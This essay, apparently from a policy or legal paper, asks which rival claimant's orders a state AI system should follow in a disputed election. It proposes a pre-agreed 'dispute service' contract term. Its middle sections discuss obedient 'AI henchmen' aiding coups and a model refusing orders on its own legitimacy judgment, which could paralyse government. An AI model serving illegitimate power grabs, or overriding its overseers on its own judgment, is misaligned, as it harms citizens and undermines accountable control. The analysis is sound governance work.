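On these assumptions, suspending the service barely affects the president's ability to pay his troops, because wages change little from month to month. Suspension would do more damage if he used the same system to sort intelligence reports, since last month's answers would be no use to him. If the central bank cut him off, as the BCEAO did to Gbagbo, that would threaten wages under all three arrangements.

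The assumption that the engineers stay matters most. If they left, the cloud customer might have no replacement all month, and the other two systems would run only until something broke. An engineer who changed the passwords before leaving could stop either of those two systems on the first day, which the foreign supplier could not do. The president would then try to get the passwords back. The new board in Tripoli took about two weeks to overcome a similar problem.

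## Which claimant's orders a state AI system should follow

In the hypothetical standoff, the defeated president could keep his AI system running because his engineers stayed, and the system carried out his orders because his officials had the passwords. Designers could make a system follow some other rule, but they would have to choose it before a dispute, when nobody knows who the claimants will be.

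### The argument from obedience

The worry about obedient systems rests on three premises:

1. A state AI system does what its authorised user tells it to do.
2. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, his officials usually hold the credentials of an authorised user.
3. The work that the system does for him helps him stay in office.

If all three are true, a government that replaces its clerks with an obedient AI system makes it easier for a defeated president to stay in office, even if nobody intended this.

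*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and bureaucrats to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. An official who obeys an illegal order also risks prison, which a program does not. The article uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that serve the person instructing them and break the law whenever it helps that person and the risk is worth taking. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders who replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them no longer need human supporters to seize power.

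The premise about obedience is true of most orders that matter in a standoff. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, and a model might refuse to help soldiers fire on a crowd. But an order to pay the army on the last day of the month looks the same whichever claimant gives it, and there is no obvious reason for a model to refuse it.

The premise about credentials fits a lost election better than a coup. When a new board took over Libya's central bank in 2024, it lacked the passwords at first. If plotters seize a palace while the elected government's staff still hold the credentials, an obedient system works against the plotters until they get a password. Obedience therefore helps whoever is inside the ministries, which may be the rightful government.

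A state AI system does little to help a claimant pay soldiers, because the claimant can reuse last month's payroll file. It helps much more with tasks that would otherwise need hundreds of willing people, such as sorting intelligence reports or deciding tax demands.

In Côte d'Ivoire, most of the desertions from Laurent Gbagbo's side came only when Alassane Ouattara's forces advanced, which suggests that human refusal to follow orders is a slow check on a claimant. An AI system doing the deserters' paperwork would have kept running until someone cut its power.

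### The argument from reassignment

The opposing argument is that an outside institution can take away an incumbent's authority without entering his capital. The BCEAO's ministers did this to Gbagbo in December 2010, although the bank's Abidjan branch kept paying him for a month. An AI supplier could probably act faster, since it can close an account remotely in minutes.

This only works if the outsider has some technical control over the system, as a cloud supplier does. Outsiders can therefore do the least about an obedient system when the incumbent has the most control over it.

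An outsider that chooses between rival governments also needs the right to do so. The BCEAO's ministers had that right because Côte d'Ivoire had joined the bank under a treaty that put them in charge of it, whereas a software company has only a contract with its customer. If the company's directors give the challenger control of the account because they think she won, they are settling another country's constitutional dispute without being asked.

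Outsiders will not always choose well either. In Côte d'Ivoire, UN officials had checked the tally sheets before the ministers acted, but in Venezuela, the United States decided whom to recognize according to its own policy. If US recognition had determined who controlled a state AI system, control would have passed from Juan Guaidó's side to Delcy Rodríguez, a senior member of the government that his side had tried to remove.

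Even a well-chosen reassignment removes an incumbent only if he cannot manage without the asset. Both Gbagbo and Panama's Manuel Noriega held on for a time after losing control of their governments' bank accounts. A president with ten good engineers and a downloaded model might hardly notice the loss of an AI supplier, but one whose ministry staff have forgotten how to work without the cloud could be in trouble within days.

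Outsiders can thus sometimes undo the advantage an incumbent gains from being obeyed, but this does not make them the right people to choose his replacement.

### Illegal orders and rival governments

Lawyers and AI developers have paid more attention to illegal orders than to rival governments, although working out who is president can be much harder than recognising an illegal order.

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use "law-following" AI agents, which serve the person instructing them but refuse to break important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional laws. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. An agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive post.

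O'Keefe and colleagues assume for simplicity that one human instructs the agent, and mention in a footnote that real arrangements may involve several. In a standoff, two people claim to be that human, and each calls the other's orders illegal.

The article leaves open how an agent should work out what the law requires. An agent that relied on its own reading might act on very unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, leaving aside the possibility that a judge takes a bribe. The two methods could have given different answers in Abidjan. The Constitutional Council, the highest court on elections, had already declared Gbagbo the winner, so an agent that deferred to it would have obeyed him. An agent that read the electoral code for itself might have concluded that the Council should have annulled the vote, in which case neither man had won yet.

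An AI agent that deferred to Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal would have obeyed Maduro. Law-following AI is a good defence against a president who breaks the law while judges are still independent, but a poor one once the president has filled the highest court with allies.

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether such agents would intrude on the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the agents had to accept the president's interpretation, a president who lost a disputed election could issue a legal opinion that he had won, and the agents would have to accept it.

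These questions remain open. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than forty scholars without trying to state a consensus. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines whether the proposal is technically feasible and whether it fits existing law. A promise that an agent will refuse illegal orders gives little assurance if its training fails under pressure, and few people would be free to check the agent's behaviour during a standoff.

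Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, deals more directly with seizures of power. Under it, Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, notes that this encourages refusal rather than merely allowing it. The constitution's questions about legitimacy include whether someone is gaining power fairly, such as by winning an election, or through fraud, coercion or evading constitutional limits. They also include whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account.

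Such questions give the clearest answer when one claimant has openly defied every count and every court. In Côte d'Ivoire, each side could accuse the other of fraud, and Gbagbo had a ruling from the court with the final say. Claude might have reached the same conclusion as the UN, but only by deciding that a count mattered more than that ruling.

Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Governments may well want specialised models for defence and intelligence, where a refusal would matter most.

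OpenAI gives its models less room to judge such matters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI revised these rules in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

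A ministry that built a pension system on an OpenAI model would probably count as the developer in OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions take priority. If two ministers each claimed to run the ministry, the ranking would not settle which one the model should obey, because both would claim to be the developer. In practice, the model would probably treat whoever controlled the account as the developer.

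In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in difficult cases. A disputed presidency would be such a case.

### Six rules in two disputes

A state could build its AI system to follow any of six rules for choosing between rival claimants. Neither Côte d'Ivoire nor Venezuela is known to have run its government on such a system, so the results below are inferences from who held the ministries, whom other states recognised and what official bodies had decided. They also assume that the system's supplier is American.

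| Rule | Côte d'Ivoire, from December 2010 | Venezuela, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the credential holder | Gbagbo, whose officials ran the ministries | Maduro, then Rodríguez from January 2026 |
| Follow the supplier's host state | Ouattara | Guaidó from January 2019, no clear president after January 2023, Rodríguez from March 2026 |
| Follow a named domestic body | Ouattara under the electoral commission, Gbagbo under the Constitutional Council | Guaidó under the National Assembly, Maduro under the Supreme Tribunal |
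| Suspend service | Nobody, for about four months | Nobody, possibly for years |
| Provide only listed routine services | Pensions and existing wages continue, and neither man can redirect them | The same, though the list becomes outdated |
| Let the system judge legitimacy | Ouattara if it relies on the count, Gbagbo if it defers to the highest court | Depends on how it reads the constitution and the 2018 election |

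Obeying whoever holds the credentials is the only rule that gives a clear answer at every date in both countries, and it always favours whoever is in the capital. The rule has some advantages, since the system does not have to assess elections, no foreign government can redirect it, and pensions are still paid.

But if having a password is enough to command the system, people may use force to get one, as the kidnappers in Tripoli may have tried to do. A state can reduce this danger by dividing the most powerful credentials among several institutions. If the treasury, the audit office and parliament all had to approve a change to the standing instructions, kidnapping one administrator would achieve little.

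#### The foreign veto

A rule that the system should obey whichever claimant the supplier's host state recognizes gives a foreign government a veto over who can run the country's ministries. An election in the host state could also pass that veto to a new government, even if nothing had changed in the country that depends on the system.

Defenders can answer that the supplier must obey its own government anyway, and that a company can read a statement of recognition more easily than it can judge an election. Judges in New York and London have relied on such statements for the same reason. This is a good argument for letting a supplier stop when its government forbids the service, since no contract can authorise an American company to break American law. But it does not show that the supplier should hand the system to the claimant its government prefers.

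A claimant who does not control the country could also do little with the system. Even if a supplier had given Guaidó the passwords to every ministry's AI system in 2019, he would have had no officials in those ministries to check a marriage record or visit someone claiming benefits.

Suppliers also have their own interests. OpenAI's goals for the Model Spec include keeping its "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational harm. A company with that goal will find it hard to defend a foreign customer against the company's home government.

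Consent given in advance is a better answer to the objection that foreigners would hold a veto. The Ivorian parties gave the head of the UN mission the job of certifying the election before anyone knew who would win, and he later certified Ouattara's victory.

#### A captured court or commission

Naming a domestic body to decide which claimant the system should obey avoids giving foreign governments a veto, but the incumbent may control that body. Gbagbo and Maduro both had allies on the courts that ruled for them.

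Requiring two of three bodies to agree makes capture harder. Suppose the incumbent has an independent 20 per cent chance of capturing each body. A rule that names a single body then fails 20 per cent of the time. A rule that requires two of three fails about half as often, 10.4 per cent of the time, because the incumbent has a 9.6 per cent chance of capturing exactly two (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and a 0.8 per cent chance of capturing all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

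That gain depends on the certifiers being independent of one another. If the president appoints both the judges and the election commissioners, a president who has captured one body is more likely to have captured the other, and the third certifier cannot outvote them. At least one certifier should therefore owe its position to someone other than the president.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for ordinary disputes about the law. They worry that a single judge could change how every law-following system behaves, and propose that such cases go first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. A random draw would make it harder to arrange a favourable court in advance, but it would not help much where the ruler has appointed most of the judges.

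#### Suspension and routine services

Suspending the system means no one has to decide which claimant is president, but it mostly harms people waiting for benefits and permits, as in the hypothetical standoff described earlier. Suspension is easier to defend for surveillance or military planning systems, where stopping may prevent harm and does not interrupt anyone's pension.

While two governments claim power, a state AI system could be limited to a list of routine services. It would go on paying pensions and registering births but accept no new projects from either claimant. The state owes these services to its people whoever governs, just as it still owes its debts when its government changes.

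Soldiers' wages are the hardest item. If they are on the list, the system helps to pay the army that keeps a defeated president in office, but leaving them off may mean that tens of thousands of armed men go unpaid or that the president uses an old payroll file. Using a payroll fixed on a date before the election would exclude late additions, such as the fighters whom the Houthis put on Yemen's army rolls, but would also leave some genuine recruits unpaid.

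Routine services still help the incumbent, because a country is easier to rule when pensions arrive on time. This drawback is worth accepting, because the pensioners did not choose the dispute and a challenger who wins by stopping their pensions makes her own first months in office harder.

#### A system that judges legitimacy

A system that judged legitimacy for itself could refuse to work for a claimant it recognised had stolen an election, but its judgment would depend on the information it had. An incumbent who controls the state's data could give it forged tally sheets and block outside news. The model may also have learned about the country mainly from foreign reporting, and might then give too much weight to foreign governments' opinions.

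Errors would also spread differently if an AI system replaced officials. If each of 500 officials independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing to serve a claimant, about 150 will refuse and the work will slow down. If a single model replaces them and has the same chance of refusing, either all the work stops or none of it does. A mistaken refusal by the model could paralyse an elected government that is resisting a coup.

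The best reply is that people in government also judge the orders they receive, and that an AI system unable to do so would carry out any abuse it was told to commit. A soldier can refuse to fire on protesters without deciding who won the election. An AI system could likewise refuse to delete votes, fabricate evidence or cut off a province's pensions as punishment, whichever claimant gave the order.

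This narrower kind of judgment fits both law-following AI and Anthropic's example of the soldier. But many orders that keep a president in power are lawful for any president to give, so the system needs some other basis for deciding whose lawful orders to follow.

### A contract term agreed in advance

A workable arrangement can combine several certifiers, a list of routine services and a rule that the system refuses plainly illegal orders. The version outlined here is an untested proposal. The government and the supplier would sign the agreement, and parliament would approve it, well before an election. During a dispute, the system would enter a restricted mode called "dispute service", in which it keeps providing the listed services but neither claimant can redirect it.

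| Question | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Who certifies authority? | The electoral commission, the highest election court and an outside election mission approved by parliament. Each registers a signing key at least 90 days before the vote. Two of the three decide. |
| When does dispute service begin? | When two certifiers name different winners, or when a president's term ends and no successor has two certificates. |
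| What happens while they disagree? | Neither claimant can change the standing instructions, add administrators or copy the weights. |
| Which services continue? | Pensions, benefits, health records, registration of births and deaths, and wages for people on the payroll 90 days before the vote. |
| Which services stop? | New hiring, bonuses, intelligence work, policing and bulk searches of personal data. |
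| For how long? | Until two certifiers agree, up to 180 days, with the supplier's fees already in escrow. Two certifiers may extend it even if they disagree about the winner. Otherwise the supplier gives 30 days' notice before leaving. |
| What does the system log? | Every order, the credentials behind it, the system's response and any attempt to change its instructions. All three certifiers receive copies, and another goes to a store abroad. |
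| What if the host state intervenes? | The supplier informs the certifiers and applies for permission to continue the listed services. It gives control to nobody without two certificates, unless its own law leaves it no choice. |

The 90-day rule for keys stops an incumbent who loses an election from replacing the commissioners and obtaining a new certificate. Applying the same cutoff date to the payroll stops him from hiring large numbers of supporters just before the vote. Genuine replacements, for example when a commissioner dies, would need exceptions, which two of the three certifiers could approve.

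O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could set aside official acts by lawless AI agents. After the dispute, a restored government could use the log to cancel a tax demand that a claimant had sent to punish opponents, while leaving a widow's pension in place. The log should use case numbers instead of names where possible, because a list of who received help from which claimant would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

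How well the contract can be enforced depends on where the system runs. The supplier can impose dispute service on its own cloud even if the incumbent objects, but if the system runs on the state's servers, engineers in the capital could eventually remove the restrictions. Divided credentials would slow them down and a signed log would make the change visible, but soldiers could still force the engineers to make it.

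### The term in a disputed election

In another invented country, an election takes place on 1 March and the president's term ends on 30 April. The state pays 300,000 people an average of 300 a month, so its monthly wage bill is 90 million. The payroll includes 60,000 soldiers on average pay. The state's AI system runs on a foreign supplier's cloud.

On 8 March the electoral commission declares that the challenger won with 52 per cent. A week later the election court cancels the votes of the northern province and declares the president the winner. Two certifiers have now named different winners, so dispute service begins.

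The president's officials order the system to add 6,000 new guards to the payroll, give every soldier a 20 per cent bonus and stop the pensions of 40,000 people in the north. A treasury administrator who supports the challenger orders it to stop all army wages. The system rejects all four orders and records who gave them.

On 20 March the president dismisses the election commissioners and appoints new ones, who certify him the same day. Their certificate does not count because their key is less than 90 days old. Without that rule, he would have two certificates less than three weeks after losing the vote.

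Everyone on the old payroll receives their wages on 31 March, and the northern pensioners receive their pensions. The system has denied the president 1.8 million for the guards and 3.6 million for the bonus, a total of 5.4 million, or only 6 per cent of the ordinary wage bill. It has protected 40,000 pensioners but also processed 18 million in wages for the soldiers who guard his palace.

The challenger's supporters are likely to find the soldiers' wages hard to accept. But leaving soldiers off the list would probably have gained her little, because the president could have sent February's payroll file to the central bank. It would also have let opponents of any future president-elect stop the army's pay by starting a dispute.

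The outside mission finishes checking the tally sheets on 5 April and certifies the challenger. She now has two of the three certificates, so dispute service ends. The supplier prepares credentials that her officials can use from 1 May, when her term begins. Until then the president keeps ordinary access. Because an outgoing president can do a good deal of damage in 25 days, a sensible version of the contract term would bar him from using that access to hire guards or alter the payroll. The outline would need another line to say so.

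On 1 May the president is still in the palace, but his officials cannot log in to the AI system, while the challenger's can. She can keep its intelligence work switched off and produce a correct payroll, but the central bank obeys the president and rejects her payment file. The contract has settled who may command the AI system, but not who commands the bank or the army. The president has to govern with old files and whatever officials will work for him, which weakens him, though perhaps not decisively.

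Other assumptions would produce worse results. If the supplier's home state recognised the president in April and ordered the supplier to restore his access, the company would probably obey, regardless of the certificates. If armed men had forced the original commissioners to sign a false certificate with their registered key, the system could not have detected the threat. Keeping one part of the key abroad and having certificates take effect only after three days would give the commissioners a chance to disown a forced one.

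The same term would have favoured Ouattara in Côte d'Ivoire, where the electoral commission and the UN mission agreed that he had won, although the Constitutional Council declared Gbagbo the winner. Gbagbo might then have seized the servers, as he seized the central bank's branches. In Venezuela, the electoral authority had declared Maduro re-elected in 2018 and the Supreme Tribunal supported him, so he would have had two certificates before Guaidó made any claim. The term covers elections, so it would not have settled whether to obey Rodríguez in January 2026, when Maduro's capture left the presidency empty. Drafters could add a certifier for vacancies, but Guaidó's claim had depended on whether the National Assembly could declare the presidency vacant.
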